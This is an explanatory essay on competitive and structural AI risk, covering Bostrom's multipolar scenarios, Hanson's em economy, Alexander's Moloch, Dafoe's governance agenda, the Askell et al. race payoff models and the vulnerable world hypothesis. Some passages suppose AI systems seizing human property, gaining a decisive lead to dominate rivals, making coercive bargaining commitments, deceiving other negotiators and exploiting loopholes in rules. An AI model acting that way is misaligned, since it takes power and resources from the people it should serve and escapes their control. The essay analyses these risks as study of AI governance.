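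Property rights can protect some people. Bostrom imagined clans that each own their own property. A clan that multiplies without limit ends up poor, but one whose wealth grows faster than its numbers gets richer per head. If a government keeps taking from the second clan to support the first clan's offspring, everyone moves towards subsistence. So the welfare payments that make unemployment harmless at first may fail later unless somebody also limits reproduction. Digital minds would make such limits politically awkward. *Superintelligence 17* records a participant's point that it would be hard to give everyone a vote, let almost everyone reproduce and still stop the rich from buying elections, since money could buy new voters.

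Bostrom also doubted that humans could invest as well as machines. A superintelligent investor supplies both money and skill, so its wealth may grow faster than that of a person who supplies only money. The human share of the economy would then approach zero, as the hobbyists' share did in his 2002 argument, though the amount that humans own might still increase. This difference in growth would disappear if the control problem, which is a technical one, were completely solved, because people could then have machines manage their savings without any conflict of interest. If it is not solved, the machines may also find ways to take what humans own.

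### Minds selected for productivity

Bostrom wrote that if the machine workers are conscious, their welfare may matter more than anything else about this world, because there could be so many of them. He thought it would make little difference whether they were slaves or free, because a free worker on a subsistence wage has no more left over after necessities than a slave does. Investors would also prefer to copy workers who are happy to work for that wage.

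In Bostrom's scenario, a firm might train an em for years, save its state after a holiday and a good night's sleep, and start thousands of copies from that state each morning. Deleting the copies in the evening would be cheaper than letting them rest. Whether they enjoyed their single day would depend on which mood made them most productive. Bostrom did not claim that they would suffer. If joyful eagerness proved best for business, their era could even be "quite paradisiacal", but he saw no compelling reason to assume that it would.

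In this part of the chapter, Bostrom assumed that people had perfected methods for giving machines the right motives. The workers do exactly what their owners want, but competition causes trouble by shaping those wants. This argument is much closer to a purely structural one than his worries about human property are.

The outcome gets worse when firms can take minds apart. An em might send its arithmetic to a specialist program, hire another to put its thoughts into words, and let a third make its personal decisions. Standard parts work together more easily, so those who use them outcompete those who don't. Ems that insist on remaining whole are in the same position as the hobbyists from 2002. Eventually there may be only clusters of specialised programs, perhaps none of them conscious. Bostrom called this "A Disneyland without children", a society of economic miracles with nobody there to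 benefit.

This conclusion depends on whether the most efficient minds resemble human ones and whether a system can be that capable without being conscious, and nobody knows either. Bostrom conceded that the most efficient minds might resemble ours. For instance, a mathematics program might work well only with a language program made to fit it, and then outsourcing thought would hardly be possible. He offered the empty world as an extreme case that we can't rule out, and his argument does not show that it is likely.

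In 2002, and again in *The Future of Human Evolution*, a forerunner of this chapter, Bostrom had argued that evolution's good results so far do not guarantee good results later. In 2014 he added that many behaviours people value, such as music and humour, may have evolved as hard-to-fake signs of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Future minds might show their fitness with less effort by letting an auditor inspect their source code.

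A participant in the reading group asked why, in that case, men don't already court women with certified accounts of their wealth and social skills. Another answered that the first man to try it would look odd. An easier signal therefore does not automatically replace a more demanding one among people who care about looking normal, but this is less reassuring about minds that investors have selected for output, because they may not care about that.

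### How one power could still take over

Bostrom did not expect a multipolar world to last. It could end, for example, if a second breakthrough let one power conquer the others. Two AI projects might become superintelligent a few days apart, too close together for either to dominate. But if they then did research thousands or millions of times faster than people, a lead of a few days could be enough for one to finish a decisive new technology first. Retaliation would also deter digital minds less than it deters humans, because an attacker that lost nine-tenths of its population could restore the dead from backups. Bostrom acknowledged that the leader's advantage would vanish if spying and other leaks spread technology as fast as researchers invented it.

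Organisations might also grow until one dominates. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, had argued that competition among ems would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would have no office politics and would need little supervision, so it could become much larger than today's firms or states. A government could staff its police with copies of one loyal em and replace each copy before its opinions drifted. There might be enough copies to watch every resident. Shulman thought a state could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or to make totalitarianism permanent.

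The parties might also agree to form a singleton. All of them would gain by avoiding wars and arms races, but a treaty has to overcome several difficulties.

- Each side has to know whether the other is cheating. New technology would help inspectors, but it would also help cheats. A leader could order a secret weapons programme, have the memory of the order erased, and then pass a lie detector test.
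- Somebody may have to enforce the treaty. An agency strong enough to overrule its most powerful signatories would in effect already be a singleton, and the parties would have to give it the right motives.
- The parties have to divide the gains. An AI might be able to bind itself, visibly and irrevocably, to reject any deal that gives it less than 99%, leaving the others to choose between 1% and nothing.

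Bostrom saw no clear reason why bargaining should delay an agreement for long if the parties were going to reach one. If they were not, they might fight until one coalition won, or fight forever. His prediction that a singleton could follow "almost immediately" is quite speculative. Superintelligent negotiators may be better at designing an enforcer they can all trust, but also better at deceiving each other.

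Bostrom ended the chapter by returning to the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe what they do. Having many AI systems leaves this problem unsolved and adds the problem of coordinating them. He therefore went back to how to make a single superintelligence safe.

### Moloch and the economy without people

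*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The blogger Scott Alexander was an early reader. His Slate Star Codex post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), published in July, contrasted Bostrom's page on the empty society with Hanson's milder view of a similar future. Later that month, his *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extended the race to the bottom far beyond AI and safety. Alexander argued that people competing for anything may have to give up any other value that does not help them win, and still end up in the same relative positions. He called such situations multipolar traps and named the force behind them after Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. Las Vegas was one of his examples of a system that grew out of incentives without serving human values. As a remedy, he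 hoped for a "Gardener", a power that optimises for human values, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a good singleton.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replied that Alexander's essay was too pessimistic because it seemed to assume that people are completely selfish. It argued that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This objection is reasonable where a little goodwill is enough to sustain cooperation, but less convincing where competition also decides who survives, because selection may gradually remove even that 5% of unselfishness. Alexander's essay gave structural pessimists a memorable name for their worry, and a post from the Future of Humanity Institute, *Moloch*, raised the possibility of researching it there. But the essay's trap covers everything from casinos to superintelligence, so the idea is little help in judging how likely any particular case is. That depends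 on the payoffs and on whether anybody can enforce a limit.

Alexander described a more specific danger in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of Hanson's book on ems, and expanded on it in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change is profitable. An automated investment fund then buys the company, and its customers become other automated companies, which need batteries for the trucks that carry their raw materials. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep growing without serving anybody. In the simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever.

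Alexander then argued against his own idea. The first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so human demand should lie at the bottom of every chain. Humans should also be the ultimate shareholders. A closed loop serves no human demand, and nobody would have an obvious reason to finance one. It could still arise by accident, because each layer may depart slightly from the purpose of the one below it. As an illustration, if each layer kept 99% of the previous layer's purpose, only 37% would be left after a hundred layers. Alexander admitted that he did not know whether a whole economy could drift this way. One of his commenters thought that the economy could move only as fast as people put AI systems in charge, which would leave them time to change course.

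Even companies with human shareholders might become hard to control. Alexander expected a superintelligent company to find loopholes in any rule that limited its profits, so regulating companies would require solving the technical problem of giving AI systems the right goals. But he thought superintelligence would probably transform the world before such an economy could develop. Critch's "production web" of 2021 is a similar scenario, and work on gradual disempowerment also took up the worry that an economy might stop needing people.

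### Hanson's less bleak judgement

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of copied minds in great detail. He expected sudden changes in the speed of growth because they had happened before. By his estimates, which Bostrom cites, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies and every 909 years in farming societies, and it doubles every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

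Hanson's baseline for the em economy is more cautious. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the economy doubles at least once a month, which would make it nearly 17 million times larger after two years. The ems come from about 1,000 scanned people and form clans that may contain billions or trillions of copies. Yet most ems earn little more than the cost of their energy and hardware. Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, as Fitch noted in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

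Hanson and Bostrom therefore agreed about wages, but Hanson found them less alarming. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *The Age of Em* on Bet On It, Hanson reminded readers that almost all animals, and most humans of the past, have lived near subsistence. Caplan thought this attempt to calm people backfired. Hanson's point also doesn't answer Bostrom's main objection. Bostrom allowed that poor ems might be happy, but he feared that competition would remove happiness, or the capacity for it, if that was profitable.

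Hanson often reasons that ems would behave as people do because they are copies of people. Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that firms would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If he is right, the em world would lose much of what makes it seem familiar even before anyone redesigned a mind. Hanson answered that most of his predictions would withstand this criticism, and challenged Caplan to test five randomly chosen pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It and remained sceptical.

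The larger difference between Hanson and Bostrom is about which period matters. Hanson deliberately studied an early era in which people can copy an em but cannot take it apart or combine it with others. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) called Hanson's book too conservative to deal with later eras of stranger minds, and questioned its assumption that intelligence is very hard to understand. Bostrom expected the era of human-like ems to be brief, because billions of copies of the best researchers would be working on something better. The empty society he feared would come after the period Hanson forecast, so Hanson could be right about the early ems without making that fear less plausible.

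They also differed in tone about who would benefit. In a conversation that Caplan reported on Econlib, Hanson said that the small minority of future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, while most creatures recognisably descended from us would live near subsistence. Someone who cares only about biological humans could find that acceptable, but anyone who also counts the ems has to ask whether their lives are worth living. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias to Alexander's review, Hanson claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems came next, but less on how likely that was or how valuable the resulting civilisation would be. He attributed part of Alexander's dislike of modern civilisation to a preference for the values of our forager ancestors.

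Hanson's world is hard to call an existential catastrophe if trillions of ems lead worthwhile lives and their descendants do too, but it is one if it leads to Bostrom's empty society, however fast the economy grows. Because nobody can tell in advance which would happen, Bostrom thought it very valuable for somebody to remain able to intervene. Hanson's scenario of light regulation has no obvious place for such a power.

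## From race models to a governance research programme, 2015 to 2019

Whether anyone could intervene in a world like Hanson's depends partly on how freely a society can refuse a technology its rivals adopt. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, studied this question before he turned to AI. In a 2015 article he defended a version of technological determinism, a family of claims that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society. Most scholars of technology used the term only as a criticism, and preferred to explain a machine by the people who designed, paid for or fought over it.

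Dafoe thought both sides could be right, at different scales. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that researchers who study a few people closely tend to find free choices, while those who compare whole civilisations over centuries find trends that nobody seems to control, such as ever faster transport. He proposed that competition connects the two. Any group can ignore or ban a new technology, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually copy the second or lose its resources to it. He said that technology only opens the door, and it is "military–economic competition that forces us through".

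His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology altogether, which is probably too strong. As an island, Japan could maintain these controls for about two centuries. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to come back with more ships. A revolution followed over the next fifteen years or so, and Japan's new rulers set out to learn about Western industry.

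Dafoe admits that few cases are this clear. People usually anticipate the pressure and adapt before anyone threatens them. This makes the theory hard to test, because a society that modernises without any visible threat can also count as evidence for it. "Eventually" can also mean a long time, since Japan's choice lasted two hundred years.

In the 2013 race model, a team that takes more precautions is less likely to win. Dafoe's argument implies that the team may also lose the money and people it needs to continue. If so, a company's good intentions matter only while it remains competitive.

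### Arrangements that nobody can leave alone

People can also be stuck in a bad arrangement without any rival threatening them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about how this happens, though AI is not its main subject. One of his examples is the intravenous feeding of infants in the United States. For years the standard mixture contained soybean oil, which can damage infants' livers, even though some doctors had evidence that a fish-oil mixture was safer. Yudkowsky asked why a rich society full of people who care about babies did not fix this quickly.

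He offered three kinds of explanation. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. They may have no reliable way to learn what somebody else already knows. Or a system may be broken in several places, so no single person can improve it, even though everybody would be better off if they all changed together.

Academic publishing can illustrate the last kind, with invented numbers. Suppose publishing in an old, expensive journal is worth 5 to each researcher. A new free journal would be worth 6 to each if everybody used it, but only 1 to someone who moved there alone. Nobody moves, although they all agree the new journal is better. If they all moved on the same day, they would stay there without anyone forcing them.

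The researchers need help only once to escape this trap, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to keep enforcing any agreement. It therefore matters a great deal which kind of trap an AI race is, and Yudkowsky's examples can't settle that. They are also a poor guide to how common such failures are, because he chose them for being broken.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *AI Governance* (2018) set out what researchers in the new field should study. He distinguished AI safety, which is about how to build AI, from AI governance, which is about the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it.

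Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk. AI could make totalitarian governments much harder to overthrow, it could make war between great powers more likely, and people could build superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values. He thought a race between companies and countries would probably make this third risk much greater. The fourth risk, which he called "value erosion from competition", could remain even if humanity escaped the other three. Each party would repeatedly have to choose between what it ultimately wants and what will keep it powerful enough to compete.

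The fourth risk is Bostrom's hobbyist problem from 2002, restated for companies and states. In a later handbook chapter, also called *AI Governance*, Dafoe presented the race to cut safety as one case of this risk. Competitors can sacrifice any other value in the same way if keeping it puts them at a disadvantage, and his contemporary examples were privacy, equality, sustainability and decentralised technology.

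Much of the 2018 agenda consists of questions. Dafoe called it "plausible and important" that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but asked whether the conclusion was robust. He cited a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart. He also asked how confident a leading team could be about its rivals' progress, what might set off a race between states, and how one might end.

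He did offer some conjectures about when states would cooperate on AI. It is more likely if they

- see a strong common interest in an agreement,
- already trust each other,
- agree on what compliance means,
- can verify it quickly and publicly,
- risk little if the other side cheats, and
- have little to gain by cheating themselves.

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other areas of cooperation on the last four, but might do better on the first if governments came to see racing as an existential risk. He was also hopeful about trust, because China and the West got on well compared with the parties to other arms races. Their good relations were already in doubt by August 2018, and he mentions the American trade war with China in the same document.

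He was much bolder about institutions, writing that with the right ones these risks could fall radically and perhaps disappear, while without them it might take "a technical miracle" to get through safely. But he also warned that his focus on extreme risks did not necessarily mean he thought them very probable.

### Talking about a race

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A few months later two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, argued in a conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), that such talk is dangerous in itself. They distinguished the dangers of racing rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Even if nobody is racing yet, governments that keep hearing about a race may feel insecure, stop discussing what they want AI for, and become less willing to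 work with the supposed enemy. If they then hurry to catch up, they start a real race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended talking about AI as a shared priority for the good of the world.

The American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which followed a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead, makes it plausible that talk of a race can start one. But people also talk about races because they see one already happening. If each side would gain by racing whatever the other did, avoiding the word "race" would hardly help. Dafoe cited the warning in his agenda but still used the word throughout. Whether talk can start a race depends on the payoffs, which researchers at OpenAI examined in detail the following year.

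### The developers' payoffs

Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggested that this is most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. These pressures looked weaker in AI, so AI companies might behave differently. Customers can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, and its developers may not be able to either. Many of the people it harms may never have bought it. A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another, and if progress comes in a sudden leap, the law may not adapt in time.

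Askell and colleagues then set out the choice between two companies. To cooperate is to develop AI responsibly, with acceptably low risks and acceptable evidence that they are low. To defect is to fail to do so. Companies that cooperate in this sense can go on competing in every other way. Company A's payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | a | b |
| A defects | c | d |

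If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability p, A should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

This gives five ways to make cooperation more attractive. Askell and colleagues call them high trust (a higher p), shared upside (a higher a), low exposure (a higher b, so that a developer loses less by cooperating alone), low advantage (a lower c, so that there is less to gain from exploiting a careful rival) and shared downside (a lower d).

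In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to run safety tests, a = 5, b = −3, c = 7 and d = −1. The condition becomes 8p − 3 > 8p − 1, which is false for every p, so A does better by skipping the tests however much it trusts B.

Now suppose a company that skips the tests loses 3 in reputation if its rival runs them, because customers can see the difference. If both skip, customers have no careful rival to compare them with, so only c changes, from 7 to 4. The condition is now 8p − 3 > 5p − 1, and A should test if p is more than two-thirds. If both companies test, neither gains by skipping, since 5 is more than 4, and if both skip, neither gains by testing alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The researchers' choice between journals has the same structure.

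Changing each payoff by 3, one at a time, shows that the factors are not interchangeable.

| Change | A should test if p is |
|---|---|
| None | never high enough |
| Low advantage: c falls from 7 to 4 | above 2/3 |
| Shared upside: a rises from 5 to 8 | above 2/3 |
| Low exposure: b rises from −3 to 0 | below 1/3 |
| Shared downside: d falls from −1 to −4 | below 1/3 |

In the last two rows, A should test only if it expects B to skip. Each company would prefer that the other test, so more trust makes testing less likely. Askell and colleagues note that trust can have this effect in some games. For both companies to keep testing without outside enforcement, a must be greater than c, which only shared upside and low advantage can achieve. The other two factors still help in combination. If c falls to 4 and b rises to 0, for example, testing is better whatever the rival does, and the companies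 no longer need to trust each other.

The stag hunt also shows when talk of a race can cause one. If c is 4 and each company is 70% confident that the other will test, testing has an expected value of 2.6 and skipping 2.5, so both test. If a few alarming speeches reduce their confidence to 60%, those values fall to 1.8 and 2.0, so both skip, even though the payoffs are the same. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both companies would skip anyway. So Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning matters most where cooperation is possible but fragile. Askell and colleagues also warned that needlessly adversarial rhetoric could become self-fulfilling.

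### When the companies meet again

Askell and colleagues thought that a game with a single round was likely to make the problem look worse than it is, since real companies make many decisions and can reward or punish each other. Suppose A and B are back in the original prisoner's dilemma, but each promises to test until the other skips and to skip forever after that. A company that breaks the promise gets 7 once and −1 in every later round, instead of 5 each time. If δ is the probability that there will be another round, keeping the promise is better when

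5/(1 − δ) > 7 − δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ is more than 1/4. That is not a demanding condition for companies that expect to be in business for decades. But the threat works only if a company that cheats still has to face its rival afterwards. As Askell and colleagues acknowledge, very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round. A cheat might gain a lead that puts it beyond punishment, or cause a disaster that ends the game for everybody.

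Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies: correct false beliefs about how far the companies' interests conflict, work together on shared research problems, open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, and reward high safety standards. OpenAI had already promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. The history of self-regulation suggests that such promises need some support. They compared the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is generally considered more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real sanctions.

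Their call for openness could conflict with Dafoe's agenda, which had suggested that if close races are more dangerous, it might be better for the leaders to keep their capabilities from spreading. A company could do both only if inspectors could check its safety work without learning its best methods. Dafoe treated this as an unsolved research problem.

### Assumptions nobody had tested

The companies' dilemma depends on an advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that there might not be one in AI, and cited studies arguing that companies that enter a market late often do better because they can learn from the leader. They described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction. They also believed that many AI companies would prefer a safer industry, but they had no measurements of what the companies stood to gain or lose, so nobody could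 tell whether the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither.

The matrix also assumes that a company knows whether it is cooperating and that its rival can see this. Askell and colleagues pointed out that in practice a company might neglect safety without meaning to, and that an agreement might be too vague for anyone to say who had broken it. They wrote about companies and left later researchers to ask how races between governments would differ.

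Finally, the matrix, like the 2013 model, treats safety as something developers can get by spending enough time and money. That assumes the technical problem can be solved at a price a company could pay. Askell and colleagues did count a willingness to abandon unsafe projects as part of responsible development. If no amount of testing would make a system safe, cooperating would mean not building it, and keeping that promise would cost a company much more than keeping a promise to run more tests.

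## The vulnerable world hypothesis, 2018 to 2019

Askell and colleagues asked whether companies would be careful with one technology. At about the same time, Bostrom asked the broader question of whether a civilisation organised like ours could survive everything it might invent. Bostrom (2018) circulated a working paper on this, and *Global Policy* published the final version, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in November 2019. Most of it is about bombs, germs and surveillance, with only a small part on AI.

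### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributed to luck rather than wise policy. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent things.

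A simple calculation (not Bostrom's) shows how the danger could add up. If each invention has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, the chance that a thousand inventions include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 5,000 inventions it is below 1%. A clean record over the first thousand would therefore not be very surprising, and it would be weak evidence that the next few thousand would be safe. But disaster becomes nearly certain only if the risk per invention doesn't fall too quickly. If it fell by a thousandth of its current value with each invention, the chance of having drawn no black ball would never fall below about 37%.

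Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it excluded would have wondered what the secret was, and some of them would have worked it out.

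The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. "Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population.

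Humanity could recover from many such events, so this threshold is well below an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know when disasters would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. He also mentioned a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. The structural pessimists' argument requires the stricter version, which evidence for the weaker one does not establish.

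### The semi-anarchic default condition

One of the three features of a world in this condition is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Every state bans murder, for instance, but murders still happen. Societies survive this because a murderer usually kills few people, but they might not if a murderer could easily destroy a city.

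Global governance also has no mechanism that reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake. The earlier example likewise had no authority that could have fined both companies.

The remaining feature is that people have diverse motives. Many people and states care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Weak policing is so dangerous because of them, whereas weak global governance would be dangerous even if everybody had ordinary motives.

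### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorted the possible black balls by who would do the damage and why.

| Type | His example | Who does the damage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people with extreme motives | Misuse by a few |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | Failed coordination among the powerful |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many actors, each doing slight harm | Failed coordination among the many |
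| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people who misjudge a risk | Bad luck, which coordination would not have prevented |

A technology doesn't have to be both very easy to use and able to destroy the world in a single use to create a type 1 ("easy nukes") vulnerability. Bostrom imagined a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. But if the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

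**Safe first strike.** By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whoever fired first would have survived fairly well and destroyed the other side. Both governments could have wanted peace and still gone to war, because each feared that the other was about to fire. This type is the closest to the AI races in the earlier models.

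In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases would have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single actor could devastate civilisation, but every driver and factory would contribute a little, and each would gain by continuing. Bostrom guessed that a private gain of perhaps less than 1% of a person's income could tempt half of humanity into an action that would be disastrous if that many people took it.

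**Surprising strangelets.** A type 0 vulnerability is a hidden hazard. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thought it lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The paper adds that no meaningful calculation could easily have produced such a figure.

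Even so, the atomic bomb is not a clean example of type 0, which Bostrom reserved for cases where the key people would have proceeded even if they were well coordinated. If scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had needed ten years to settle the question, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. That would be a coordination failure, which is type 2a. Bostrom's cleaner example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter". The known chance of this is negligible, and the greater worry is that the analysis has a hidden flaw.

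### Ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. Bostrom considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and found two of them inadequate on their own.

Bostrom first considered restricting technology. Stopping it altogether would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, and he thought such permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Banning only the dangerous parts is also difficult. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are too intertwined to suppress one at a time. Von Neumann thought that attempts to separate secret military science from open science had worked for perhaps five years.

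Bostrom was more hopeful about changing the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. People could avoid research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, and fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Delaying a dangerous technology by even a month can matter if the risk is high every month until a defence arrives. But delay can't solve the problem if attack is permanently easier than defence.

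He then considered changing people's motives. This could help a great deal with safe first strike, because only a few governments would have to become friendlier. It would help much less with easy nukes. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. If there are 8,000 of them, and the number required is equally likely to fall within each doubling from 1 to 8,000, then halving the group prevents the disaster only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000. That range is one of about 13 doublings, so the chance is about 8%.

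That left preventive policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimated that the system could cover everyone for about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total.

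Bostrom's remedy for safe first strike is a global authority that bans the weapons, inspects every state and perhaps keeps an arsenal of its own, because surveillance inside each country would not stop countries from attacking one another. An easily made germ would require both domestic surveillance and global governance, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else. A singleton could provide this governance, but the authority would need only enough power to solve the coordination problems that would devastate civilisation if left unsolved.

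### What Bostrom did and did not recommend

Bostrom did not say whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claimed that the possibility gives people a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He did not judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against, and said almost nothing about how to overcome the difficulties.

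Bostrom did argue against waiting for a black ball to appear. The superpowers lived with an obvious danger of nuclear war for decades, spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, and achieved only limited disarmament. A full surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory result within days of its publication. He therefore discussed building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. As more modest first steps, he suggested background checks in some biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and stronger support for the treaty against biological weapons.

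### The dangers of the remedy

Bostrom himself described many of the dangers of surveillance and world government. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellions, and people with unpopular opinions could not hide. A world government with a bad ideology might be the permanent bad singleton he had warned of earlier. Even a system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He replied that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more reckless one during a crisis. Engineers might also design the system so that several independent parties had to approve its use, though he acknowledged that more study was needed to determine whether this would work.

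This reply leaves out that humanity could recover from many kinds of devastation, while a permanent and sufficiently repressive world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2002 definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance removes a 10% chance of devastation and that a fifth of such events would have been existential, so that it removes 2 percentage points of existential risk. If it also adds a 3% chance of permanent tyranny, it prevents many deaths but makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Someone mainly concerned with existential risk could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedy.

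Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian ideologies and regimes radicalise many of those who would want to destroy civilisation. He named the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after her experiences in China's Cultural Revolution. Gradually tightening surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If halving the residual changes the risk by only 5 or 10%, doubling it may not change the risk much either.

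Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would act on humanity's behalf. They were responding to Sears (2020), who proposed that security policy should protect humankind as a whole, because national security policies can make existential threats worse. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name, and they treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. Ćirković replies that some critics, including Hobson and Corry, have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only in proportion to the threat. That is a fair defence against the charge that Bostrom simply wanted a panopticon, but it leaves open the question of who would be in control. Bostrom wrote that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on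 everyone else would be enough.

### Inventions that depend on one another

Another objection to the urn analogy is that inventions are not random draws. Ćirković points out that engineers develop each technology in steps from neighbouring ones, so researchers might be able to map the possibilities and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can find a fault in a car without inspecting every part because he knows how the parts work together.

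The earlier calculation changes if inventions are not independent. Suppose they come in families of ten that are either entirely safe or entirely black, and that each invention still has a 0.1% chance of being black. A thousand inventions then amount to a hundred independent draws, and the chance of drawing no black ball rises from 37% to 90%. People could also learn about the rest of a family from its early members, if those gave some warning.

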